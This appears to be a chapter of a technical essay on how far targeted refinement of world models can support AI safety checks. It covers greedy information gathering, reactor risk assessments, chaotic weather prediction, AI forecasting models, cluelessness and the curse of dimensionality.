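Let ψ stand for everything observed so far, and let Δ(*e* | ψ) be the gain that one can expect, given ψ, from observing a further item *e*. The condition is that this gain is never negative and never grows as observations accumulate:

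Δ(*e* | ψ) ≥ Δ(*e* | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains everything in ψ and possibly more.

This is a law of diminishing returns. For example, a second rain gauge in the same field adds less than the first. Under this condition, *k* greedy steps achieve on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best possible strategy achieves in *k* steps.

The reason is easiest to see when the gains are known in advance. At each step, there is a gap between what the greedy strategy has achieved and what the best *k* items would achieve. Adding all *k* of those items would close the gap, so with diminishing returns at least one of them would close at least 1/*k* of it on its own. The greedy strategy picks the item with the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap. After *k* steps, at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap is left, which is always less than 37 per cent.

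A gatekeeper has a slightly different problem, since it has to reach the ceiling at the lowest cost. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) covers this version. The greedy strategy picks the largest expected gain per unit of cost until it reaches a target *Q*. Golovin and Krause had claimed that this strategy costs at most 1 + ln *Q* times as much as the best one. According to *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024), others later proved a factor of 4(1 + ln *Q*), and 1 + ln *Q* holds when the items are independent.

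In the hundred-part model the target is 90 units of 0.1 point, so the factors are about 22 and 5.5. A factor of 22 gives a weak guarantee. If the best strategy for a problem with the same target needs four refinements on average, the greedy strategy is only guaranteed to need at most 88 on average. It often needs fewer, and Golovin and Krause give a way to calculate a tighter limit from the data at hand.

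Choosing each measurement based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose an embankment has 1,000 measuring points, and water seeps through at every point beyond some unknown one. Someone who measures at the middle, and then at the middle of whichever half remains, needs ten measurements to find where the seepage starts, while someone who must fix the list in advance needs nearly all 1,000 to be sure of finding it. The certificate consists of two neighbouring points, one dry and one wet. Uncertainty that looks spread over a thousand places may therefore take only a handful of measurements to resolve.

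The guarantees are averages over a known prior, which limits their use in safety checks. If errors in that prior make the estimated gains wrong by up to a factor of two, the 63 per cent guarantee falls to 39 per cent. Under Knightian uncertainty there is no prior, though Golovin and Krause mention related work that bounds the amount of checking needed in the worst case. The guarantees also hold only if looking at an item doesn't change anything, and drilling boreholes can weaken an embankment.

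The main limit is synergy, where facts are worth more together than separately. Suppose a model has 1,000 switches and the verdict is the parity of ten of them. The best strategy reads only those ten. A greedy strategy, which always reads the most informative switch next, has nothing to guide it because no single switch is informative on its own. It picks at random until it has read nine of the ten, which takes 819 readings on average, and only then can it identify the tenth as informative. The greedy strategy therefore models most of the switches, even though the decision-relevant uncertainty is concentrated in 1 per cent of them.

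Golovin and Krause prove a stronger result with "treasure hunts", in which groups of items encode the location of a treasure in a complicated way. The best strategy finds the treasure with relatively few items, but no efficient algorithm comes close to matching that strategy unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong.

Confirming that no part fails requires checking every part, as computing parity does. But each part found to be harmless lowers the safety bound a little. A greedy strategy can therefore follow the bound instead of the verdict, while parity has no similar quantity to follow.

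### A little information can be worth nothing

Ordinary measurements can also have increasing returns. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value.

Suppose an operator has to choose how far to open the sluice, and can buy a gauge of any quality from useless to perfect. A reading from a barely useful gauge slightly shifts the operator's probabilities, and so the best opening. But the payoff is almost flat near the best opening, like the ground near the top of a hill, so a small adjustment gains almost nothing. If the quality of the gauge is θ, the adjustment is proportional to θ and the gain to θ², so a gauge a tenth as good gives about a hundredth of the benefit.

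The result requires the signal's probabilities and the best choice to vary smoothly with the signal's quality, starting from no information. *Expanding Multi-Market Monopoly and Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2021) points out that the original version also covers only signals with a finite number of possible values. The result does not apply to signals that are rare but conclusive. A survey with a 1 in 100 chance of revealing the full state of the embankment is worth a hundredth of full knowledge, so its value grows in proportion to that chance from the start. The result also does not apply when the operator is exactly undecided between two quite different actions, because then even the slightest hint has value.

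A check with a fixed ceiling can be even less forgiving. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the embankment is weak, that a release would breach a weak embankment, and that the ceiling is 1 per cent. A test gives the right answer with probability *r*, whichever state the embankment is in. After a reassuring result, the chance of weakness is

0.1 × (1 − *r*) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − *r*) + 0.9 × *r*],

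which falls to 1 per cent only if *r* is at least 11/12, or about 92 per cent. A single test that is right 90 per cent of the time leaves the risk at 1.2 per cent and is worth nothing. Yet two independent tests that are each right only 80 per cent of the time bring it down to 0.7 per cent if both are reassuring. An operator who values tests one at a time would buy neither.

Adding a little detail to every part of a world model may leave the safety check's verdict unchanged for a long time. Resolving all the uncertainty in one part can help immediately, but only if that part is enough to change the verdict.

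### Two nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers publish figures that show such profiles in real systems. A probabilistic risk assessment lists the ways an accident could damage a reactor's core and adds up their frequencies to get the core damage frequency. Each item on the list is a cutset, which combines an event that starts the accident with the failures that let it go on to damage the core, and is therefore a certificate of danger. An accident sequence groups cutsets that follow the same course.

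The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes an American reactor design, reports a core damage frequency concentrated in a few accident sequences. Its assessment models 791 sequences, of which the top 10 account for 79 per cent of the frequency, the top 19 for 90 per cent and the top 58 for 99 per cent. The leading sequence alone accounts for 29 per cent. In that sequence, a pipe that should carry emergency water to the reactor breaks, and the other line from the main water tank then fails to deliver water.

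In their *PCSR* (2012), a safety report on the British version of the European EPR reactor, AREVA and EDF give a flat profile and conclude that there are "no significant outliers".

| | AP1000 | UK EPR |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency per reactor-year | 2.4 in 10 million | 7.1 in 10 million |
| Share of the leading cutsets | top 100: 86% | top 50: 36% |
| Cutsets that make up 95% | 500 | more than 11,000 |
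| What the figures cover | faults inside the plant at full power | also fires, external hazards and shutdown periods |

To cut the total to a tenth, as in the example of 10 and 1 per cent, the AP1000's designers would have to eliminate 19 of the 791 sequences, or somewhat under 200 of about 19,000 cutsets.

The comparison isn't quite fair because, as the last row of the table shows, the EPR's figures have a wider scope, which brings in more kinds of accident. But scope can't explain the whole difference. In *Severe Accidents*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review of the AP1000, coolant leaks account for about 85 per cent of the core damage frequency. The EPR's largest group of starting events, failures of the outside power supply, accounts for 21 per cent, even when failures that follow a reactor shutdown are included. If all these failures fell within the narrower scope, they would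 still make up only about a third of the EPR's risk within that scope.

The designs explain part of the difference. The AP1000 relies on gravity and stored energy to cool the core in an emergency, and few components have to work. The EPR relies on pumps, diesel generators and electronics, so far more combinations of failures can stop the cooling. Both design teams also used their assessments to find and fix weak points. This tends to flatten a profile, because designers fix the largest contributors first. Targeted refinement has the same effect on a model, so a bound that falls quickly at first may then fall much more slowly.

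The choice of unit matters as much here as in the invented example. A single component can appear in thousands of cutsets. The AP1000's risk is much less concentrated by component than by sequence. Its most important component is a strainer that could clog, and making it perfect would lower the core damage frequency by only about 21 per cent. Perfecting the next most important component would lower it by 10 per cent. The EPR's risk looks less spread out when counted by individual failures than by sequence. One human action, starting a fast cooldown within 30 minutes, appears as a failure in cutsets that make up 14 per cent of the total. A better study of how operators behave in that half-hour would make the estimates for all those cutsets more precise.

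These figures show where the risk is, but that may not be where the uncertainty is. If engineers already know the frequency of a cutset precisely, there is nothing to refine, however much it contributes to the risk. A plant's risk profile also depends on who assessed it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compared two plants of identical design, Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri. According to the plants' own assessments, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek.

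The most serious gap is accidents that aren't on the list. In a study of five American plants, the NRC advised caution about any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, partly because of events the analysts had not considered. The AP1000's figure is about 40 times lower than that. A sound over-approximation would have to allow for the missing events. If it allowed 1 in 100,000 for them, they would make up about 98 per cent of the bound, and resolving all 19,000 listed cutsets would lower the bound by about 2 per cent.

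## Chaotic dynamics

A model can include every part of a system, follow the exact laws and still predict badly, because small errors in the starting measurements may grow. According to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, scientists tacitly assumed until the 19th century that if they knew roughly where a system started, they could predict roughly where it would end up. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz described systems for which this assumption fails. Their states always stay within fixed limits, but two states that differ slightly at the start can later differ considerably. This is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and a system with both properties is, roughly speaking, chaotic.

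Chaos seems to rule out targeted refinement. If a small error anywhere in the model can grow to dominate the outcome, every part of the model must be precise.

### How errors grow

A simple chaotic system starts with a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by ten, drops the whole part, and repeats. For example, 0.31415926 becomes 0.1415926 and then 0.415926. Each step moves the digits one place to the left and discards the first, so any error becomes ten times larger. Someone who knows only the first eight digits at the start knows nothing about the number after eight steps, and predicting each further step requires one more digit.

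The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast such errors grow. If two states start a tiny distance δ apart, their distance after a time *t* is about δe^(λ*t*). More exactly, λ is the value that

(1/*t*) × ln(distance at time *t* ÷ δ)

approaches when δ shrinks to zero and *t* then grows without limit. In the digit example λ is ln 10, or about 2.3 per step. A positive exponent means that errors grow exponentially.

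Suppose a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches Δ. Setting δe^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and solving for *T* gives the prediction limit:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If the error may grow a thousandfold before the forecast becomes useless, the limit is about 20 days. Measurements ten times more accurate extend that limit by (ln 10)/λ, which is less than 7 days. A 60-day forecast would need measurements about a million times more accurate.

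The logarithm also affects what targeted refinement can achieve. Suppose a hundred measurements contribute equally to the starting error, and a cautious verifier adds up their contributions. With the same doubling time, the gains are:

| Measurements made perfect | Starting error that remains | Days added to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 2 |
| 90 | 10% | 6.6 |
| 99 | 1% | 13.3 |

The first 50 improvements add two days, and the next 49 add more than eleven. When the error is spread like this, improving only a few measurements adds very little time. But if one measurement contributes 99 per cent of the error, perfecting it alone adds 13 days. The exponent is the same in both cases, so a system can be chaotic whether its uncertainty is concentrated or spread.

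Errors grow only in some directions. In Lorenz's best-known model, which has three variables, they grow along one direction, shrink along another and stay roughly constant along the third. Only the part of an error that lies along the growing direction matters for long. If a system with a thousand variables has only a few growing directions, a few well-chosen combinations of measurements may be enough to correct the errors that grow.

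### A limit that better data cannot move

The formula for *T* sets no upper limit, because a small enough δ makes *T* arbitrarily long. But Lorenz (1969) argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that some fluids have a finite range of prediction "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the argument with round numbers. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose boxes 10 kilometres wide give a useful forecast for seven days. Boxes half as wide push the error down to smaller whirls of air, but errors in small whirls grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the finer boxes add only three and a half days. Halving the boxes again adds half as much again, and so on:

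7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Each time the width of the boxes is halved, the model needs four times as many to cover the same area. After seven halvings it has over 16,000 times as many boxes as it started with, and the forecast still extends a little short of 14 days.

The sum is finite only because errors grow faster at smaller scales. If they doubled at the same rate at every scale, each halving would add the same number of days and there would be no limit. In Lorenz's calculation, the limit also requires the small scales to contain enough of the energy. With constants chosen to resemble the earth's atmosphere, he found that individual clouds are predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the main objection, that he combined equations for two-dimensional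 flow with an energy distribution that fits them poorly. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues, also from two-dimensional equations, that interaction among many scales can make the largest motions more predictable.

People usually use "butterfly effect" to mean that small causes can have large effects. This is sensitive dependence, which is already present in the three-variable model. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, explain that Lorenz meant an absolute limit on how far ahead prediction is possible. In 2014 it was an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard laws of fluid flow, have such a limit. The paper concluded that the atmosphere behaves as if it had one, for disturbances much smaller than the weather but still much larger than the scale at which friction between molecules smooths the air. It adds that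 the effect is intermittent and that forecasters can often predict when it will occur. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, conclude that a real butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular friction damps out such a tiny disturbance.

Beyond the time limit that chaos places on prediction, modelling the whole system fails, as does refining selected parts of the model. Even a model of every cloud would not help a verifier predict the weather on a particular day six weeks ahead.

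### Planes over the Pacific

Within the limit that chaos sets on prediction, meteorologists have tried targeted refinement on a large scale since the 1990s, sending aircraft to take extra measurements where a forecast seemed most vulnerable. *Impact of Targeted Winter Storm Reconnaissance Dropwindsonde Data* (Hamill, Yang and colleagues, 2013) describes how the American programme chose its flights.

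1. Forecasters pick a storm that may strike the United States within a week, and mark where it would do most damage.
2. Computers produce many forecasts from slightly different starting states. Where these disagree about the storm, a statistical method traces the disagreement back to earlier differences upstream, usually over the Pacific.
3. For each of a set of possible flight tracks, the method estimates how much measurements along it would reduce the disagreement.
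4. The forecasters request the best flight two days ahead. The plane drops instruments that measure the air as they fall, and the data go into the next forecast.

Targeted observation closely resembles the refinement loop that chip designers use, with diverging forecasts in place of spurious counterexamples. The results were modest. *A Review of Targeted Observations* (Majumdar, 2016) reports that the average reduction in forecast error outside the tropics is typically less than 10 per cent. In the tropics, the extra data usually improved forecasts of cyclones' paths. ECMWF, the European weather centre, reports that in an Atlantic campaign with 21 cases, twice as many forecasts improved as got worse, and that the benefit varied with the forecasting system.

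Field campaigns lack a fair comparison because they don't also fly to random places to test whether observations there help as much. *The value of targeted observations* (Buizza, 2007) reports experiments that made this comparison. Buizza's team at ECMWF reran forecasts for 183 days, adding or removing observations in selected patches of ocean. They chose the target patches by calculating which small disturbances would grow most within two days over the region of interest, and placed comparison patches of the same size at random. The table shows the effect on two-day winter forecasts for North America.

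| | Target patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in error when the patch supplies the only data from the ocean | 27.5% | 15.7% |
| Rise in error when the patch's data are missing from a full set | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Over an ocean with no existing data, a random patch gives more than half the benefit of the best one, so the uncertainty is only mildly concentrated. With the usual data in place, the target patch gives eight times the benefit of a random one, but both benefits are small. The best patch also changes with the weather. Over an ocean with no existing data, a fixed patch based on the average of all the daily targets cut the error by 20.9 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent for the daily targets themselves.

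Hamill and colleagues then tested the American programme's 2011 season, which included 98 flights and 776 dropped instruments. They ran the European centre's forecasts with and without the extra data and found no significant difference, even where forecasters expected the worst weather. Storms the forecasters had marked as high priority seemed to benefit no more than the others.

This isn't good evidence that chaos makes targeting ineffective. The forecasts already used about ten million other observations, and the 10 to 20 instruments on a flight may have been too few to cover the sensitive area. An earlier comparison of three forecasting systems, cited by Hamill and colleagues, is more telling. It found that only a small majority of observations improve the next day's forecast. Much of the improvement comes from many observations that each help a little. The hundred-part model, where no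 short list of refinements is enough, has the same pattern. Hamill and colleagues suggest using satellites to take many more measurements in the sensitive regions, which would keep the targeting but make each target much larger.

The experiments also measured average error, but a safety check needs an upper limit on the error. An observation can improve forecasts on average without reducing the worst-case error.

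### What AI weather models have changed

AI models can now forecast the weather well after training on about 40 years of reconstructed weather data. On many common measures, they beat the best physics-based models with a tiny fraction of the computation. Meteorologists had doubted for decades that anyone could forecast well from past data alone, and one estimate put the necessary records at about 10^30 years. That estimate assumed that a forecaster must find a past day almost identical to today, which neural networks don't need to do.

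In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. GraphCast is a neural network, so a computer can calculate how any change in the starting state would affect the later error. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed and adjusted the starting state step by step to bring the two closer. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and every case improved. In 61 cases, they optimized over 32 days, and the forecasts were still detectably better than chance after 33 days. These forecasts met the usual standard for usefulness for 27.5 days.

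The method requires data on the later weather, so it can't produce real forecasts. It shows that good starting states exist but doesn't provide a way to find them in time. Some of the gain came from correcting GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim ran another AI model, Pangu-Weather, from the adjusted states, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

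For targeted refinement, the size and shape of the adjustments matter more than the record. On average, the adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and they covered the whole globe. Their average pattern strengthened air circulation in the tropics, but adding it to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent over 30 days, so nearly all of the improvement came from corrections specific to the day. This suggests that the uncertainty behind a long forecast is spread out, though Vonich and Hakim did not test how few adjustments would have been enough.

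They conclude more broadly that small-scale errors may affect the large-scale weather only weakly. But GraphCast may leave out the process that sets the limit. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) started forecasts from states that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. In a detailed physics-based model, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours, first in areas of rain and storms. None of the six AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth, and in others, including GraphCast, the growth came from rounding errors and similar numerical noise. In two models, this growth vanished on a different type of processor.

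Selz and Craig also reduced the starting differences in stages. In the physics-based model, the forecasts lasted steadily longer until the uncertainty was about a tenth of today's. Further reductions helped less and less, and the forecasts levelled off at 12 to 13 days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that produce a range of forecasts. In all four, errors moved from smaller to larger scales as they should. But only one model began with very small differences at fine scales, and it failed to amplify them quickly. The other three started with differences too large to test this.

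Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace both the missing error growth and the good forecasts to the training data, which omit small and fast motions. They trained networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than one trained on all the variables at every step. It had learned the average influence of the fast variables without their rapidly growing errors. Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts are useful for 9.3 days, but the version with one-hour steps has faster error growth and its forecasts are useful for only 2 days.

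More detail made these predictions worse, which suggests that chaotic systems don't always need global modelling. But a good predictor can be a poor basis for a safety bound. A sound over-approximation has to include the rapid separation of nearly identical states. A verifier that started from very precise measurements and relied on Pangu-Weather's 24-hour version would compute too narrow a range of outcomes, so its bound may be too low. This fault hardly shows with today's measurements, because the starting errors are large and the AI models handle the growth of large errors realistically. Selz and Craig caution that some rare weather patterns may be exceptions.

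### When chaos affects the verdict

A double pendulum, which consists of two rods joined end to end, is chaotic, and nobody can predict where its tip will be after a minute of vigorous swinging. But if each rod is half a metre long, the tip never gets more than a metre from the pivot. This limit is an invariant that holds however chaotic the motion is, so a verifier can prove from the rod lengths alone that someone standing two metres away is safe. Chaos affects the verdict only for someone within the pendulum's reach.

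Probabilities can settle some of the remaining cases. In the digit example, if harm occurs when the number is below 0.01 at step 20, an operator who knows eight digits of the starting number can't tell whether harm will occur. Some of the possible starting numbers lead to harm, so a world model that lists them without probabilities gives a safety bound of 100 per cent. Lowering the bound by measurement alone would require knowing at least 21 digits.

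A weak assumption about probabilities gives a much tighter bound. The harmful starting numbers lie in thin slices that together make up 1 per cent of the possible range. If the probability of each part of that range is at most twice its share of the total width, the chance of harm is at most 2 per cent, and this holds at every later step too. The operator can establish this bound without being able to predict the number. Refusing to assign any probabilities to the starting state of a chaotic system can therefore make a bound vacuous, even when a rough idea of them would be enough for a useful one.

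Forecasters can also predict averages in the real atmosphere further ahead than daily weather. ECMWF reports skilful predictions, months ahead, of monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño and of seasonal tropical storm activity in each ocean basin. A planner deciding how high to build a dam needs figures like these rather than the date of each storm.

Some verdicts do depend on the path. Suppose a crew wants to tow an oil platform across an ocean for six weeks, and records show an 8 per cent chance of a storm that would sink it. If the highest acceptable risk is 1 per cent, the check rejects the plan, and no refinement before departure will change that. Targeted refinement exists to remove false alarms, but this rejection isn't one, because nobody can know more about the weather six weeks ahead. For anyone who has to decide now, the risk is 8 per cent. The crew would do better to change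 the plan, for instance by staying within reach of a harbour and correcting course as new forecasts arrive. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI concede that their method suits domains where chaos doesn't dominate, but a rejection can be correct even where it does.

### Effects that cancel

The reservoir's specification counts only the damage that releasing the water causes, and chaos makes "causes" ambiguous. Opening a sluice stirs the air a little. Suppose this makes the weather several months later as different from what it would have been as one year's weather is from another's. Suppose also that storms flood the town in 2 per cent of years, whether or not the sluice opens. If the ceiling is 1 per cent, whether the release passes the check depends on how the specification defines "causes".

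| What the specification limits | Figure for opening the sluice |
|---|---|
| The chance of a flood that year | 2% |
| The chance of a flood that would not have happened otherwise | 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96% |
| The increase in the chance of a flood | 0 |

The release is exactly as likely to prevent a flood as to cause one, so it doesn't change the chance of a flood. A limit on harm relative to doing nothing, as in Ammann's example, should therefore compare the probability of harm with and without the action, not individual courses of events. Limiting the chance of a flood that wouldn't otherwise have happened would forbid almost any action that disturbs the air, and limiting the total chance of a flood would forbid even doing nothing.

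The verifier also has to compare opening the sluice with leaving it shut within each theory. Suppose the yearly chance of a flood is 1 per cent under one theory and 3 per cent under another, and opening the sluice makes no difference under either. If the verifier uses the higher figure for opening the sluice and the lower figure for leaving it shut, it finds an increase of 2 percentage points that neither theory predicts.

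Philosophers debate such remote effects under the name "cluelessness". In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman describes a bandit in ancient Germany who spares the life of a woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Even trivial acts can change who meets whom and which children are born, and those changes multiply over the generations. Lenman concludes that people can foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences, so they can't base their choices on the total. He doubts that ignorance justifies treating the unknown effects of each option as equally good.

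Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the unknown effects of many everyday choices cancel in expectation, as the floods do at the reservoir. Waiting ten seconds at a crossing might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might driving on, and no evidence favours either possibility. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

In her harder cases, which she calls complex cluelessness, we have definite reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. One example is giving money for bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good in the long run and that it would be bad. These arguments are about systematic tendencies, so they don't cancel as the effects of a disturbance in the air do.

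An AI system could face the same problem at the reservoir. Suppose it proposes to publish a flood forecast for every house in the valley. Good warnings would save lives, but they might also encourage people to build closer to the river. According to one theory, the service would lower the yearly chance of a fatal flood by 2 percentage points, and according to another, it would raise that chance by 3. If nobody can defend a particular weighting of the two, the check has to use the 3-point rise, which exceeds its ceiling of 1 point, so it blocks the proposal. If the service were already running and the AI proposed to shut it down, the first theory would predict a rise of 2 points, and the check would block that too.

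This disagreement is about how people respond to warnings, so better weather data would not help. If one study of where people build after receiving such forecasts could settle it, the uncertainty is concentrated, and targeted refinement can work. But insurance, house prices and spending on flood defences may each reverse the answer too. The more such factors the study has to include, the closer it comes to a model of the whole valley and its residents.

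## High-dimensional systems

The dimension of a system is the number of quantities that describe its state. Adding insurance, house prices or spending on flood defences to a model of a flood-prone valley raises the dimension, and each added quantity multiplies the number of situations the model has to cover. Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming, a mathematical method for planning in steps, named this growth the curse of dimensionality in 1957.

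### Counting the cells

When every quantity is scaled to run from 0 to 1, each range divides into 1/ε intervals of length ε. With two quantities, each interval of the first combines with each interval of the second, which gives (1/ε)² cells, and *d* quantities give (1/ε)^*d* cells. The table uses ε = 0.1.

| Quantities | Cells | Cells after halving the spacing | Pairs of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
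| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 10^20 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 10^130 | 10^200 |

A computer that checks a billion cells a second would check those in the second row in ten seconds and those in the third in about 10^83 years. The last column matters because a model of change needs the probability of moving from each cell to every other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that one pass of the standard planning method takes time proportional to the number of pairs of cells times the number of actions. The interval model of the car on the hill had 250,501 states for two quantities, or about 500 intervals for each. At that spacing, ten quantities would need about 10^27 states.

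The verifier needs a grid because it has so little information about the risk. Suppose the only guarantee is that the risk never changes by more than the largest change in any single quantity (a Lipschitz condition). Measuring the risk at the centre of a cell then determines it to within ε/2 throughout that cell, but barely constrains it in distant cells.

Choosing points more cleverly doesn't help much, even if the verifier wants only the average risk. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, prove this with a "fooling function", whose value at any point is the distance to the nearest reading. The function is zero at every reading and positive elsewhere, so the verifier can't use the readings to distinguish it from its negative, which has a different average. Estimating the average to within ε therefore takes at least (1/(8ε))^*d* readings. For ten quantities (*d* = 10)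 and an ε of 0.01, that is 93 billion readings.

Assuming a smoother function usually doesn't remove the problem either. Even if all its derivatives stay between −1 and 1, approximating a function of 100 quantities everywhere with any error below 1 takes at least 2^50 readings. Krieg and Ullrich do give other definitions of smoothness under which the number of readings grows much more slowly with the number of quantities.

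Knowing the direction of each effect can help far more. If the risk never falls when any quantity rises, it is highest where all 100 quantities are at their maximum, so a single reading there gives an upper bound on the risk everywhere.

### A lower bound for planning

A verifier usually has to follow a system over many steps. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, worked out how many readings this takes. In their setting, *n* quantities describe the state and *m* quantities describe the action, all between 0 and 1. One function gives the cost of each step, and another gives the probability density of the next state. Both satisfy a Lipschitz condition. Each step into the future multiplies the weight of a cost by a discount factor α, which is less than 1. The task is to find the lowest expected total cost to within ε, from every starting state. In the worst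 case, the number of readings is at least proportional to

(1 / ((1 − α)ε))^(2*n* + *m*).

The exponent is 2*n* + *m* because evaluating the density requires specifying the present state (*n* dimensions), the action (*m*) and the next state (*n*). The proof uses an adversary who changes the system at points where the algorithm hasn't evaluated the density.

1. Divide the space of possible readings into cells with sides of length δ, and suppose the algorithm leaves at least three quarters of them unread.
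2. In some unread cells, the adversary makes the next state slightly more likely, and in others slightly less likely, so that the system drifts towards cheaper states. The Lipschitz condition keeps each change small, but there are very many cells.
3. Together the changes lower the total cost by an amount proportional to δ/(1 − α).
4. The algorithm gets the same readings from both systems, so it returns the same answer. If the two costs differ by more than 2ε, that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

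The bound assumes that the effect of the system's starting state eventually fades. Without this assumption, (1 − α)² replaces (1 − α) and even more readings are needed. Grid methods match the bound to within a constant factor, so no method can improve on them by more than that factor in the worst case.

A gatekeeper that checks a given policy doesn't have to search for the best action, so *m* is 0 for its task. If ten quantities describe the state, halving the permitted error still multiplies the readings by 2^20, or about a million. Asking about a single starting state doesn't help, because the adversary's changes lower the cost from all of them. The 1989 paper also extended the bound to finding a nearly optimal policy. In an erratum, Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) conceded that their short argument for this extension was insufficient, but they thought the claim was probably true.

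The result covers algorithms that use only the Lipschitz condition and the readings. Engineers often have equations as well, and a proof about an equation can cover infinitely many points. The bound also describes the hardest system that satisfies the condition, and a refinement loop may do much better on other systems.

### Cells that still matter

Suppose ten quantities are uncertain, the ceiling is 1 per cent, the highest risk anywhere is 0.999 per cent, and the same Lipschitz condition holds with risk measured in percentage points. For a cell with sides of length ε, the verifier adds ε/2 to the risk at the centre to get an upper limit for the whole cell. If the limit is at most 1, the verifier clears the cell. Otherwise it halves the cell along every side and checks the resulting 2^10 = 1,024 smaller cells. After nine halvings, ε/2 is below 0.001, so the verifier clears every remaining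 cell.

The number of cells that local refinement has to check depends on how the risk changes near its highest point. Distance here means the largest difference in any one quantity.

| Shape of the risk | Cells checked | Near-optimality dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp peak: falls by the distance from the highest point | about 9,000 | 0 |
| Rounded peak: falls by half the square of the distance | about 4 × 10^16 | 5 |
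| Plateau: 0.999 everywhere | about 10^27 | 10 |

With the sharp peak, the centre of any cell that doesn't contain the highest point is at least ε/2 from that point. The reading at the centre is low enough to clear the cell, so at most one cell per round needs splitting. On the plateau, no cell clears until the last round, so targeted refinement produces the uniform grid.

The last column comes from the theory of bandits, which studies a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payoffs. *X-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and colleagues, 2010) considers a continuous range of machines, where similar machines near the best one have similar payoffs. It counts how many separate balls of radius ε fit among the machines whose payoff is within a fixed multiple of ε of the best. If this number grows like (1/ε)^*k* as ε shrinks, the near-optimality dimension is *k*. In a safety check, the points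 of highest risk correspond to the best machines. Refinement helps when *k* is well below the full dimension, because the number of cells that still matter then grows more slowly than the total number of cells.

*Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2013) defines a similar measure, the zooming dimension. It is small whenever all the nearly best points lie in a low-dimensional region, such as a thin sheet inside the cube. In the paper's worst case, the payoff is flat at some scales and very steep at much smaller ones. Nearby readings then give almost no information about where to look, so a fixed, uniform mesh does about as well as any method.

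Refinement can still take too much computation when the dimension is 0. The dimension describes how the number of cells grows as they shrink, but it leaves out a constant that may grow exponentially with the number of quantities. With 100 quantities and a sharp peak, only one cell per round needs splitting, but each split makes 2^100 new cells.

The dimension also depends on the information available to the verifier. Bubeck and colleagues show that a rounded peak has dimension 0 if distances are measured in a way that matches its shape. A verifier with information about how flat the risk is near its highest point could therefore clear cells sooner, but the check would be sound only if that flatness were proved.

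Some search methods work without such knowledge. *Bandits attack function optimization* (2026) describes one whose error after *t* readings falls like *t*^(−1/*k*), where *k* is again the near-optimality dimension. If *k* is 5, halving the error takes 32 times as many readings. When *k* is 0, the method in *A simple parameter-free and adaptive approach to optimization* (2018) reduces the error almost exponentially. These methods are good at finding dangerous points but can't establish that no worse point exists. To rule out a worse point, a verifier needs a proved limit on how fast the risk can rise between readings.

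### When earlier readings do not help

Adaptive methods choose each measurement in the light of earlier ones, while non-adaptive methods fix the whole list in advance. A classical theorem, which Krieg and Ullrich restate, shows that adaptive choice can at best halve the worst-case error if all of these conditions hold:

- The answer depends linearly on the unknown function. An average does, but the location of a peak doesn't.
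- Each measurement is linear too, as a reading at one point is.
- The set of possible functions is convex and symmetric. In other words, any mixture of two possible functions is possible, and so is the negative of any possible function.
- The method makes no random choices.

If the answer is a single number, such as an average, even the factor of two disappears.

A fixed list of choices can do nearly as well as an adaptive method does in its worst case, because the least informative result is a reading of zero every time. An adaptive method that keeps getting zeros makes a predictable series of choices, which someone could write down in advance.

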